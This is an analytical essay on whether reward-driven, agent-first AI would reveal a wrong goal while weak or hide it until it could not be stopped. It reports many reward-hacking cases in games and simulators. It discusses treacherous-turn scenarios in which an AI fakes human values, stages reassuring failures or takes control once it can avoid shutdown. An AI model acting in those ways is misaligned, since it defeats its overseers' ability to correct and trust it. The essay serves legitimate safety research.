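# Whether agent-first AI would show its misalignment early: how to judge the forecast

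## The question and the ideas it rests on

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought more of it. Researchers call such a system an agent, and some agents play chess and Go better than any human. Agents also have a long record of collecting reward in ways nobody wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a review from the AI company DeepMind, describes a boat in the racing game CoastRunners that went round in circles hitting the same green blocks instead of finishing the course, a failure obvious to anyone watching the screen.

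The program steering that boat could not hide what it did. Would far more capable successors be as easy to catch? Most of today's leading AI systems are language models, which are first trained on human text, but some researchers expect a later kind of AI that learns to pursue reward first and picks up its knowledge of people and the world along the way. Suppose such an AI were misaligned, meaning that it pursued something other than what its designers intended. It might misbehave visibly while it was still weak, giving its developers time to correct it, or it might behave well until nobody could stop it. Researchers have defended both forecasts for about a decade.

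### Learning from reward

At each step an agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action, and receives a reward and a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. Training searches for a policy with a high return, which is the discounted sum of future rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

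Rewards are often rare, so many agents also learn a value function V(s), an estimate of the return that will follow from state s. After each step, a common method moves V(s) slightly towards r + γV(s′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the new state s′. In chess, a position one move from checkmate gains a high value even though no reward has arrived at that point, and after more games the position before it does too.

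Some agents also learn a world model, an internal simulation that predicts what an action would lead to. An agent with a world model can test a move internally and reject it, instead of learning that it is bad by making it. A world model good enough to include the developers could also predict which behaviour would make them step in. The agent could then avoid that behaviour, and the developers might get no early warning of misalignment.

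The designer's intention enters this loop only through the reward and the training environment, and both can be wrong. In a stacking task that Krakovna and colleagues discuss, the designers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face and earned the reward, so it never had to learn the harder task of lifting and placing the block. Satisfying the literal objective in this way, without achieving what the designer intended, is called specification gaming or reward hacking. The height of the face was the proxy reward, the score the agent trained on. The true reward was the outcome the designers wanted, a red block standing on a blue one.

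An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching a coin, and the coin is in the same corner of every training level. The agent may learn to head for the corner instead of the coin. If it does, it will still navigate skilfully to the corner when the coin is elsewhere, even passing the coin on the way. Goal misgeneralization is this competent pursuit, in new situations, of a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

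### Learning from text

A language model, by contrast, is first trained to predict human text. In this stage, called pretraining, it goes through an enormous amount of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that came next. The model's predictions don't change the text, and the task gives it no outcome to bring about in the world. But the text is full of people who explain, bargain, keep promises and lie, so the model has to learn a good deal about these behaviors to predict it well.

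Developers train models towards goals after pretraining. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes starting with a pretrained base model, which its researchers then try to fine-tune into a helpful, harmless and honest agent, partly with data on human preferences. Reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of this later training. According to *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* (2025), extensive post-training to improve models' reasoning emerged only in September 2024, with OpenAI's o1-preview. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote that reinforcement learning had become a much bigger part of how developers make these models over the previous few years.

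### Goals first or knowledge first

Chess illustrates the difference. One network learns to predict grandmasters' moves, while another, DeepMind's AlphaZero, learns by playing against itself and being rewarded for winning. Both play well, but the imitator will reproduce a typical grandmaster's mistake because its data contains such mistakes, whereas AlphaZero chooses moves to win in every position.

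In *Simulators vs Agents*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, WillPetillo (2025) and co-authors including Sean Herrington asked what this difference means for AI risk. One post, *Aligning Agents, Tools, and Simulators* (2025), separates agent-first systems, which use their picture of the world to reach their goals, from simulator-first systems, which act as some character in their training data would act if given the objective. According to the post, agents from reinforcement learning typically begin with fixed goals and then build a model of their environment to serve them, whereas a simulator first learns a broad, approximate model of human values, and goals form inside it later.

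"Fixed goals" is a little loose, because it is the reward signal that is fixed at the start. The agent's own goal, if it can be said to have one, forms during training and may differ from the reward, as with the coin in the corner. The order still holds in the relevant sense, since reward shapes behaviour from the first step, long before the agent knows much.

An agent-first system is an AI that becomes competent mainly by learning to obtain reward through action, and acquires broad knowledge along the way. A knowledge-first system first learns broad knowledge by predicting human data, and its developers then train it to pursue goals. Today's language models are knowledge-first, no matter how much reinforcement learning they go through afterwards. The best-known candidate for an agent-first successor is what the researcher Steven Byrnes calls brain-like AGI, an artificial general intelligence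 that has not yet been invented and would use the same kind of algorithm as the human brain.

To hide a wrong goal, a system needs to know that people exist, that they would object, and roughly what they can see. An agent-first system acquires its goal before it learns these things, so there should be a period when the goal shows in its behavior. A language model, by contrast, learns from many stories about successful liars before it has any goal to hide.

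That argument doesn't establish how long the period lasts, and *Aligning Agents, Tools, and Simulators* gives a reason to doubt that correction during it would be simple. Its example is an agent-first stock trader that can profit from insider trading. Penalizing the agent for breaking the law requires measuring lawbreaking, and the agent can then do well by defeating the measurement. Penalizing that moves the problem again, until the agent fools the testers themselves. The example is a thought experiment, not a result from a trained trader, but it describes how correcting visible faults could produce hidden ones.

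### The treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a hypothetical case in which researchers test a promising AI in a sandbox, a sealed test environment, and release it because the results are excellent. Bostrom calls what follows the treacherous turn: "While weak, an AI behaves cooperatively (increasingly so, as it gets smarter)." Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning and begins to reshape the world to suit its own values.

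The Alignment Forum's entry *Treacherous Turn* explains the switch by two capability thresholds. An agent does better by trading with others than by fighting them until it is capable enough to take what it wants by force. It also benefits from looking friendly while its operators can shut it down or change its goals, which they can no longer do once it passes the second threshold.

Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, describe a scenario with three stages of increasing intelligence. At low intelligence, the AI can complete only simple tasks that people want done anyway, so the difference between its values and theirs has no effect. At intermediate intelligence, it realizes that its values differ from people's, that people would reprogram it or shut it down if it acted on its own values, and that it can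 pretend to share theirs. At high intelligence, it takes control and stops pretending.

Misalignment can also stay hidden without the AI pretending. Bostrom describes an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For a long time, the only way it can do this is to give helpful answers, show a delightful personality and earn money. Then it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work more reliably. Its goal was wrong from the beginning, but this didn't show because the AI couldn't yet pursue the goal in the harmful way.

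He adds a stranger case, in which an AI expects its programmers to give a successor much the same goal. Such an AI might not mind being terminated. It might even deliberately malfunction in some interesting and reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine the failure place more trust in the next system they design. In that case even a visible failure could mislead them, but staging one would take great strategic ability, which nobody expects of a weak system.

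### Goertzel's reply

Ben Goertzel, who has long worked on artificial general intelligence, argues in *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* (2016) that an AI which people teach human values interactively, as its intelligence rises towards the human level, will probably adopt those values in earnest rather than fake them. He gave the reasoning in an earlier post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Human values form a tangled web of judgments that depend on one another and on the surrounding culture. Goertzel thinks this complexity favors sincere adoption, though critics of AI usually cite it as a reason to expect machines to get human values wrong. He reasons that if the web is so hard to learn, learning it and also keeping up a false display of it is harder still, so a system short of computing power will adopt the values sincerely because that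 requires less computation. In his words, "maintaining a web of lies rapidly gets very complicated." He points to people who live in a foreign culture and end up sincerely adopting it.

An argument by Richard Loosemore prompted the post. Suppose an AI is told to maximize human happiness and concludes that it should put everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore argues that an AI that misreads an instruction so badly would have failed much simpler tests far earlier. For example, it might have written a sonnet when told to put a red block on a green one. This argument works well for an AI that misunderstands its instructions, but is weaker for one that understands them perfectly and has a different goal, since that AI will stack the blocks correctly for as long as doing so serves its goal.

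Goertzel named no outcome for the case in which the teaching fails, but Baum and colleagues call it the "sordid stumble". In this outcome, an AI without human-desirable values reveals that it lacks them through its behaviour before it is able to deceive people about it. They think Goertzel's view depends mainly on the AI behaving badly before it has learned that people object and before it has learned to fake good behaviour.

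Goertzel's argument applies only partly to agent-first AI, and he would not have expected it to apply fully. The thesis in his IEET post covers a system that people teach fairly consistently and thoroughly, and that has little computing power beyond what it needs to meet its teachers' requests. He sets aside pure reinforcement-learning systems because he considers them too inefficient ever to be a sensible route to an AI that must learn complex human values. An agent that trains on a hand-written reward with a large amount of computing power meets neither of his conditions. Only his claim about order still applies to the agent-first case, and it needs its own evidence.

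### What would decide between them

*Treacherous Turn* lists three considerations: how common deception is, how complex and fragile human values are, and how easily training produces robust capability compared with robust alignment. The last supports Bostrom's view, because far more tasks reward general capability than reward having exactly the goals a human has. Training may therefore keep improving an AI's capability long after it stops shaping the AI's goals.

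Goertzel saw that the complexity of human values makes them hard to fake as well as hard to instill, but his argument has a gap. An agent would need a nearly full understanding of human values to fake them convincingly across a whole life among people, whereas to pass a particular set of tests it only needs to predict what the testers will notice. As Baum and colleagues themselves point out, the difficulty of faking therefore depends on the people as well as the machine, since a clumsy deceiver can succeed if nobody looks closely and a skilled one can fail if people do.

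They also illustrate the dispute with rough numbers, in which they have low confidence. They give Goertzel's stumble a weight of 0.9 and Bostrom's turn 0.1, partly because the AI of 2017 could learn to recognize faces but was nowhere near able to outwit people with a web of lies. Leike has since reported in *Alignment is not solved* that the language model o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations and that its successor o3 "lies a lot". Those are knowledge-first systems, so they can't settle what an agent-first one would do, but the forecast can no longer rely on machines being generally bad at lying.

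The other half of the estimate has held up better. Baum and colleagues put the chance that people fail to contain a dangerous AI at 0.6 if Bostrom is right about the turn and at 0.5 if Goertzel is right about the stumble. The gap is small because containment also depends on how fast the AI improves and what barriers surround it. In their model, people may still fail to contain an AI that has revealed it is dangerous.

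### The conditions the forecast needs

A premature failure is misaligned behaviour by a system still too weak to hide it or do great harm. Agent-first AI can give useful warning through premature failures only if five conditions are all true.

1. The successor to language models is in fact agent-first. If it inherits a pretrained model's knowledge of people, it starts out with much of what deception requires.
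2. Its errors show in its behaviour. The AI that wanted a happy sponsor fails this condition without telling a single lie.
3. They show before the agent can reliably mislead its developers. This is the point on which Bostrom and Goertzel divide.
4. The weak stage, in which the agent visibly pursues a wrong goal but cannot yet reliably mislead anyone, lasts long enough for people to notice and act. A stage that begins and ends overnight in an unwatched training run warns nobody.
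5. The developers draw the right lesson. Byrnes uses the name debugging loop for the usual practice of training an agent, watching it, changing the reward or environment when it misbehaves, and training again. The loop can remove a wrong goal, or only the symptom that gave it away, and Bostrom imagines a public that sees accidents fall as AI improves and infers that smarter AI is safer.

The probability of the whole forecast is the product of these five, each assuming that the earlier ones hold. If each were 80%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the product would be about 33%. The other 67% would include treacherous turns, but also futures in which the successor is another knowledge-first system or an agent never shows a wrong goal because it doesn't have one.

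## Checking that the successor would learn goals before knowledge

The forecast of early warning depends on the claim that language models will give way to systems, not yet built, that pursue reward before they know much about people. The successor would have to gain its competence from reward instead of imitation, and it would also have to know little about people while its goals form. Researchers who expect a reward-driven successor argue mostly about competence. But a system could learn all its skills from reward and still have watched a million hours of video of human life before its first action, so it would know a lot about people from the start.

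### How a model-based agent learns

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, is the usual reference point. Its predecessor AlphaZero used the rules of chess or Go to look ahead. MuZero has no rules for this, so it learns a world model from repeated rounds of play.

1. One network turns recent observations, such as the last few frames of an Atari game, into an internal state s₀, which is just a list of numbers.
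2. Another network takes a state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next internal state. By applying it repeatedly, the agent can imagine a sequence of actions without taking any of them.
3. A third network takes any internal state and estimates which actions look promising there and what the state's value v is.
4. The agent scores an imagined sequence of k actions as r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏv(sₖ), the rewards it predicts along the way plus the discounted value of the state it ends in. It does this for many sequences, spending most of its effort on the promising ones, and then makes a move that came out well.
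5. The game returns a real reward. Training adjusts all three networks, moving the predicted rewards towards the ones that arrived, the predicted values towards the returns that followed, and the first guesses about actions towards the moves that the search preferred.

MuZero is the purest example of the goals-first order. Its training requires the internal state only to support predictions of reward, value and good moves, not to resemble the screen, so a MuZero agent would learn about people only as far as they affected its score.

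Dreamer is a series of agents by Danijar Hafner and colleagues. In the version published in *Nature* in 2025, the world model also learns to reconstruct what the agent observes, including details irrelevant to reward. The agent trains its policy and value function on short imagined sequences, and acts by following the policy without searching. This version learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations. But a world model that learns by predicting observations can also learn from observations the agent didn't make, such as recordings of people.

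### The era of experience

The most prominent case for reward-driven AI is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver and Richard Sutton. Silver led DeepMind's research on AlphaZero and on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at Go, and Sutton helped pioneer reinforcement learning. They argue that developers have used up, or soon will, most of the human data that could still improve a strong model, and that new theorems and technologies aren't in that data anyway. They also think human judgement makes a poor reward, because if an expert rates an agent's plans in advance, the agent can't discover a plan that the expert underrates.

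They would reward consequences instead, such as exam results, carbon dioxide levels or the tensile strength of a new material. Their agents would learn over months or years in one continuous stream of experience and plan with a world model.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" sketches a reward that the user can steer, because a single fixed signal would make a poor general assistant. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and output one number as the reward. That number might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken for a user who wants to get fitter, or on an exam score for one who wants to learn Spanish. The user's satisfaction would then adjust the network, so human feedback would determine which signals from the environment the agent maximized.

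Silver and Sutton apply this to the thought experiment of an AI that turns the whole planet into paperclips. They suggest that people would show concern and the reward would change before the paperclips used up the Earth's resources, though they add that perfect alignment isn't guaranteed. Their safety proposal therefore works only if people notice the problem while they can still change the reward.

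Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees with the original paper that powerful AI will consist of reinforcement-learning agents but rejects its safety proposal. For example, if an agent is rewarded for the steps a wearable tracker registers, it can earn more reward by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. He also expects a sufficiently capable agent to hide such tricks.

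Silver has since left DeepMind to build the kind of AI he described. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). Three of the six "cofounders" had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent. In June the company, which had no product, chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026).

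The clearest description of the plan comes from investors, who have an interest in making it sound distinctive. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin describe a "superlearner" with no pretraining and no imitation. It would learn everything from basic motor skills upwards by acting in a world built to teach it, and might rediscover language. A system that has to rediscover language starts out knowing nothing about people, so if Ineffable builds what its investors describe, it would learn goals before knowledge.

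Sutton has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed, and their plan is different. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep updating what it knows. They are aiming for a mind with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts. Such an agent would have people in its surroundings. Silver and Sutton make a similar point about dogs, which learn entirely from experience, although that experience includes people. A dog can also learn, without using any text, that food on the table is safer to take when nobody is in the room.

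### Brain-like AGI

Byrnes, who works at the Astera Institute, reached a similar forecast through neuroscience. He argues that because humans invented language, science and a global economy with no one to copy, something in the brain's algorithm must make this possible, and he expects engineers to reverse-engineer or reinvent it. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) classes the resulting brain-like AGI as a form of actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning, in which an actor selects actions and a critic, or value function, judges them using a world model. He expects its safety-relevant properties to resemble those of MuZero more than those of a language model. Brain-like AGI is not a simulated copy of a particular person's brain, and it need not have human drives.

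On Byrnes's account, the human cortex learns from scratch, while the hypothalamus and brainstem supply the reward, such as that pain is bad and eating when hungry is good. Many evolutionary psychologists would dispute that the cortex learns from scratch. The programmers of a brain-like AGI would write its reward function themselves. Byrnes points out in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* that a MuZero whose reward was always zero would produce random moves forever, because its world model alone would give it no basis for preferring one move to another.

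An agent uses its learned value function, not the reward itself, to judge a plan before carrying it out. Byrnes illustrates this with addictive drugs. The brain's reward function would rate taking the drug as good, but many people avoid it because they don't want to become addicted. Their value function rejects the plan, and since they never take the drug, they never get the reward that would revise that judgement. In the same way, an AI's value function could approve a plan the programmers would hate, such as copying itself to another computer, and correcting it afterwards would be too late.

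Byrnes bases his view that competence would come from reward, and not from imitation, on a difference between language models and people. In pretraining, a language model that observes the letter "a" in some context becomes more likely to output "a" in that context, so observation turns directly into behaviour. This doesn't happen in people, who hear speech as sound but have to produce it by moving the larynx and mouth. People do imitate one another, but only when they want to, and Byrnes traces that wanting back to reward. For example, someone might take up skateboarding because a friend they admire does it, but avoid it if the skateboarder is someone they despise.

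He illustrates how much of a language model's ability comes from imitation with guesses at the probability that a model produces a difficult proof. A randomly initialized model might produce it with probability 10⁻⁵⁰, a pretrained one with probability 0.1%, and one that has also finished reinforcement learning with probability 30%. Measured in bits, where each bit is a doubling of the probability, pretraining contributes about 156 and everything afterwards about 8. These guesses explain why he treats a language model's reinforcement learning as a choice among behaviours it already has.

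The argument is good evidence about where competence comes from, but much weaker evidence about when the system would learn about people. In another of Byrnes's examples, an observer with no social instincts watches a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. The observer learns what Ahmed wants, how queues work and that nobody minds, but has no wish to join the queue unless it already wants ice cream. Byrnes uses the example to show that knowing about people doesn't make an AI care about them. It also shows that a brain-like AGI could learn a great deal about people just by watching, and its developers could let it watch before reward had taught it much.

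### Are language models going to need a successor?

Byrnes's forecast also requires language models to fall short of general intelligence, and events have weakened that assumption somewhat. In the revised introduction to his series, he proposes testing whether a model can write a business plan, found a company and grow it over several years to $1 billion in annual revenue, with no human help. He thought the models of the time failed this test badly. He predicted brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, or possibly sooner or later.

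Byrnes narrowed his claim in an interview with Liron Shapira on the podcast *Doom Debates*, from around February 2026. He used to say that language models would plateau. He now thinks that was the wrong word, since chess engines also keep getting better at chess. He maintains that language models will never match a human brain in some abilities. Shapira said that agents were already completing tasks that take people several hours, and cited an estimate of 14 hours from the evaluation group METR, with the warning that the benchmark was close to its ceiling. Byrnes said the models could do more than he would have predicted if forced to guess beforehand. He suspects that coding is a special case, because AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on data and practice environments for it.

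Byrnes still thinks language models can't do open-ended learning. A model keeps most of its knowledge in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, while what it works out during a task stays in its context window, the limited text it can attend to at once. He thinks a model could come up with a new mathematical concept within that window, but couldn't spend months building further concepts on top of it. He imagines millions of language models in a sealed box for thousands of years with no new human data, and doubts they would produce anything like human science.

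Shapira suggested a fix in which another process watches the AI, takes notes and retrains it every few days. Byrnes's reply matters more for early warning than his doubts about capability do. A new field has no human texts to imitate, so something else has to determine which changes to the weights are worth keeping. If the criterion is good results, reward is training the model again, and he expects the model to become more ruthless the longer the process runs. If the criterion is something else, he expects the model to get worse. He may be wrong, but the path he describes is a problem for the forecast, because the system would know all about people before reward began to reshape its goals.

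He thinks reinforcement learning currently adds only a little to a model, because training on whether a long attempt succeeded provides far less information than training on predicting every token. He mentions a paper in which the original model, given a thousand tries, usually produced the answer that the reinforcement-trained model gave on its first, an improvement of about ten bits. He doesn't know how far to trust such papers, since researchers outside the labs may not know the best current methods.

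As of late 2026, Byrnes's claim that language models can never reach general intelligence looks weaker than it did in 2025. *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) notes that after recent progress in automating AI research, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now estimates that an intelligence explosion will begin in 2027. This is only a forecast, and much AI research is programming, which Byrnes had already treated as a separate case. But research also involves deciding what to try, and he had expected language models to struggle with novel work. His narrower claim, about open-ended learning over years, is harder to judge because his sealed box remains a thought experiment.

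If language models automate AI research first, they will probably help to invent whatever comes next. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay for the DeepMind Institute, lists a paradigm shift as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, alongside further scaling, better coordination among agents and recursive self-improvement. An agent-first system might therefore arrive after AGI, when AI that understands people is already common, and its builders could easily use that AI to give it a head start in understanding people.

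### What a hybrid would know from the start

Developers have often taken such head starts. AlphaStar first imitated recorded human games, then improved through reinforcement learning. According to Silver and Sutton, DeepMind's theorem-proving system AlphaProof started with about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs and generated a hundred million more itself. They also acknowledge that the older agents succeeded in games but never moved from simulators to open-ended problems. Language models can handle a broad range of problems because they learned from human data, and Silver and Sutton hope to combine that breadth with learning from experience.

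Human data isn't always data about people, though. A hundred thousand formal proofs contain nothing about bosses, inspections or lies. Video is different.

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, wants machines to learn how the world works mainly by watching it. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes a world model that predicts an abstract summary of what will happen, without filling in every pixel. A cost module rates the predicted outcomes, and an actor looks for the actions with the lowest expected cost. In late 2025 LeCun left Meta to develop world models at his own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, is an example of a model that learned about the world before it was given a goal. Meta's researchers trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then on about 62 hours of robot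 recordings, and only afterwards gave it goals, as pictures of the desired result. Robot arms planning with the model could pick up and place unfamiliar objects in new settings, with success rates of 65% to 80%.

Dreamer has moved in the same direction. Dreamer 4, from September 2025, learned from about 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing Minecraft. It first copied the players and then practised by reinforcement learning inside its own world model. It was the first agent to get diamonds without playing the actual game during training, though it got them in fewer than 1% of attempts. The earlier Dreamer had found diamonds without any human recordings, so it fit the goals-first order, but Dreamer 4 does not.

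Language could enter in two other ways. Silver and Sutton say that an agent might use a language model's computations to choose actions while planning, or to simulate and evaluate the consequences of those actions. Such an agent could use its planner to predict how a person would react. A language model might also supply the reward. Something has to interpret a goal like "improve my fitness" and turn it into a number, and a language model is the obvious tool. An agent trained this way could begin with no knowledge of people and still learn from its earliest rewards what a humanlike judge notices and misses.

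The table sorts the candidates by the human data they would start with.

| Candidate | Human data at the start | Would its goals form before it knew about people? |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero in a closed game | None | Yes |
| Ineffable's superlearner | None, according to its investors | Yes, unless its training world contains people or models of them |
| Oak Lab's continual learner | None in advance, but people are in its surroundings | At first, though it could learn about people early |
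| Brain-like AGI | Up to its developers | Only if they hold back text and video |
| Silver and Sutton's personal assistant | User requests and feedback, perhaps a language model | Probably not |
| LeCun's world-model systems | Internet video | No, although video may teach more about actions than about motives |
| Language model with much more reinforcement learning | An enormous amount of human text | No |

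Only the systems in the top two rows are sure to learn goals before knowledge, and one of those is a game player. Oak Lab's agent might keep to that order for a while. Brain-like AGI is the hardest to place, because Byrnes's case for it would still hold if a developer showed the system the whole internet on its first day, but the case for early warning might not. Developers will be tempted to do that, since customers want an AI that understands what they ask for, and training on human recordings is an easy way to build one.

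Holding the recordings back also has a drawback for safety. Developers could see an agent trained in a world without people exploit a faulty score, but not how it would treat a person who got in its way. They would find that out only after introducing it to people, when it might already be very capable.

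## What game and simulation agents have done wrong

Agents in games and simulators have exploited faulty scores since at least the 1990s. Most of them started with no knowledge of people, as an agent-first system would, so their failures are the closest thing to direct evidence about the weak stage. The stories have spread partly because they are funny, which also makes it easy to read too much into them.

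### Four questions to ask about a failure

Many failures have no bearing on the forecast. If a simulated robot falls over while learning to walk, for example, its incompetence is no reason to think it has a wrong goal. Cases that score higher on four questions look more like a premature failure. A clear yes counts for one point and a partial yes for half a point.

1. Did the agent pursue a wrong goal competently? Half a point goes to an agent that needed little skill, whose skill worked only inside faulty software, or that pursued the right goal by means its designers would have ruled out.
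2. Could an observer see the failure by watching the agent, without special tools? The answer is partial if the observer needed expert knowledge or had to investigate the software.
3. Did anyone trace the behaviour to the objective? The objective here includes the training environment as well as the reward.
4. Did the case teach anything beyond that one bug? A full point requires a lesson that would help someone who is building a different agent for a different task.

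### Rewards that paid for the wrong thing

The circling boat came from an experiment at OpenAI, which had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark because it assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. But the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the agent found an isolated lagoon where it circled repeatedly, timing its laps to hit three targets just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way. Its score was still 20% higher on average than human players', and higher than anyone could get by completing the course in the normal way.

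The boat meets every criterion. Its timing took skill, anyone watching could see that it wasn't racing, and the scoring rules explained why. The lesson is also general, and researchers had worked out much of it by 1999. Points for targets are a shaping reward, which rewards an agent for intermediate steps because final success is too rare to learn from. Krakovna and colleagues note that shaping can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based". This means that the designer gives every state a potential Φ(s), such as the distance the boat has covered, and the bonus for moving from s to s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over n steps, with the usual discounting, the intermediate terms cancel and the bonuses add up to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). The first term shrinks towards zero as n grows, so every route earns the same total bonus and the boat gains nothing by going in circles. Targets that reappear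 break this rule because the boat earns the points again on each lap.

Other agents had already failed in the same way. Victoria Krakovna, the DeepMind review's lead author, keeps a public list called *Specification Gaming Examples*. One entry is a bicycle-riding agent from 1998, whose designers rewarded progress towards a goal but didn't penalize moving away from it. The agent learned to ride around the goal in a stable loop. Another entry, from 1999, is a soccer robot that earned reward for touching the ball. It learned to reach the ball and vibrate against it as fast as possible.

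The Tetris player on the same list is Tom Murphy's program PlayFun (2013), which doesn't learn by reinforcement. It uses a recording of a person playing to find numbers in the console's memory that tend to go up, then tries out button presses in an emulator to push those numbers higher. In Tetris, it paused the game indefinitely to avoid losing. The failure is very easy to see, but pressing pause takes no skill at Tetris, so the case gets only half a point for competence.

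The Tetris result generalizes a little, because an agent that can stop play may do so whenever it is about to lose. PlayFun also avoided losing a hockey game by triggering a bug that made an opposing player disappear and forced a draw. Another agent, playing Road Runner, killed itself at the end of the first level so that it wouldn't lose in the second.

### Holes in the simulator

Physics simulators are approximations, and agents are good at finding their errors. Many early examples come from artificial evolution, which copies and mutates a population of controllers and keeps the best scorers. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes swimming creatures that Karl Sims evolved in the 1990s. His simulator calculated motion in small steps, and errors built up when a body part moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts,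 which drove them through the water at impossible speeds.

Creatures in a later simulator shrank to a few cells because the program used coarser time steps for small bodies. Their lowest cells could sink into the ground between steps, and the program then pushed them out with a force the creatures didn't have to supply. This let them move across the floor by vibrating.

Anyone watching those creatures could tell that something was wrong, but the failure in Robert Feldt's 1997 aircraft brake experiment was harder to catch. Feldt was evolving software to stop a plane as it landed on an aircraft carrier, by adjusting the pressure on two drums attached to a cable. He expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions turned up almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. The scores were too good too soon, and Feldt could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he began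 to suspect the simulator. The evolved software was braking so hard that the number for the force overflowed the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, which the simulator scored as a perfectly gentle landing. The case influenced later work on using evolution to test software, though its lesson is more about bugs than about goals.

Hide-and-seek is the best example of agents that kept finding new loopholes. In an experiment retold in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had two teams of reinforcement-learning agents play the game in a simulated playground of movable blocks, ramps and walls. The hiders earned reward for staying hidden and the seekers for finding them, and the hiders got a head start.

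The first version of the playground had no edges, so the hiders learned to grab a wall and run backwards with it forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The designers put walls around the playground and added a penalty for leaving it. The teams then developed the kind of tactics the designers had hoped for. The hiders closed off the entrances to their rooms with locked blocks, and the seekers used ramps to get over the walls.

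Then both teams found flaws in the simulator's physics. Agents could apply a force to themselves even when they weren't touching the ground, so a seeker could climb onto a box using a locked ramp and "surf" the box to the hiders' shelter. The hiders learned that pushing a ramp into a corner at the right angle sent it through the wall and out of play.

These agents had the goal their designers chose, winning at hide-and-seek, but pursued it with methods the designers didn't want, so they lose half a point on the first question. They get the full point for the lesson, because fixing one exploit did so little to help the designers predict the next.

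### Cheating inside a world model

One failure from 2018 is relevant because it happened inside a learned world model, which many proposed agent-first systems would also use. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained one network to compress each frame of a game based on Doom into a short code, and a second network to predict the next code. Together the networks imitated the game. A small controller then trained entirely inside this imitation, where monsters shot fireballs at it.

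The controller scored well by moving in ways that sometimes kept the monsters from firing at all. When a fireball began to form, the controller moved to extinguish it, which no player of the real game can do. Ha and Schmidhuber, quoted by Dharna and colleagues, attribute this to the controller's access to the predicting network's hidden states, which is like giving a player access to the game engine's memory. The controller could therefore look for situations unlike the training data, where the network's predictions were wrong. A policy that relies on such errors usually fails in the real game.

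The failure was easy to see because this world model could turn its codes back into pictures. MuZero doesn't produce such pictures, so an observer of a similar failure there would see only an agent playing worse than its model predicted. Planning with a learned model makes this kind of error likely. Krakovna's list includes an entry on planners that tend to choose plans that rely on the parts of the environment they model worst.

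### New cases from 2026

*AI Finds A Way* also includes previously unpublished first-hand accounts. One comes from Jakob Foerster, who worked on a research benchmark based on the strategy game StarCraft II in which a separate agent controls each unit of an army. In the first experiments, rewards rose and his team thought the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers looked at the behaviour, they saw that the units had learned to run out of the area where the agents had control. StarCraft's built-in computer player then took over and fought fairly well. The team fixed this by changing how the boundary worked.

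Agents in the same benchmark repeated the CoastRunners failure in another form. One version of the reward function rewarded them for damaging an enemy's health or shields, and the shields of the Protoss, one of the game's races, regenerate. The agents learned to stop short of killing Protoss units, wait for their shields to recover and damage them again.

The oddest case comes from the dungeon game NetHack. Klissarov and colleagues wanted an agent to reach the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. They built a reward from a language model's judgments of what looked like progress, and used it to train a reinforcement-learning agent. The agent succeeded 40% of the time on a task that earlier methods had often failed.

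The agent stayed on the first level instead of going down to look for the Oracle. It hunted for a monster called a yellow mold, then killed and ate it, which made the agent hallucinate. In NetHack, a hallucinating player sees every monster change into another one at each step. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success counted this as finding the Oracle.

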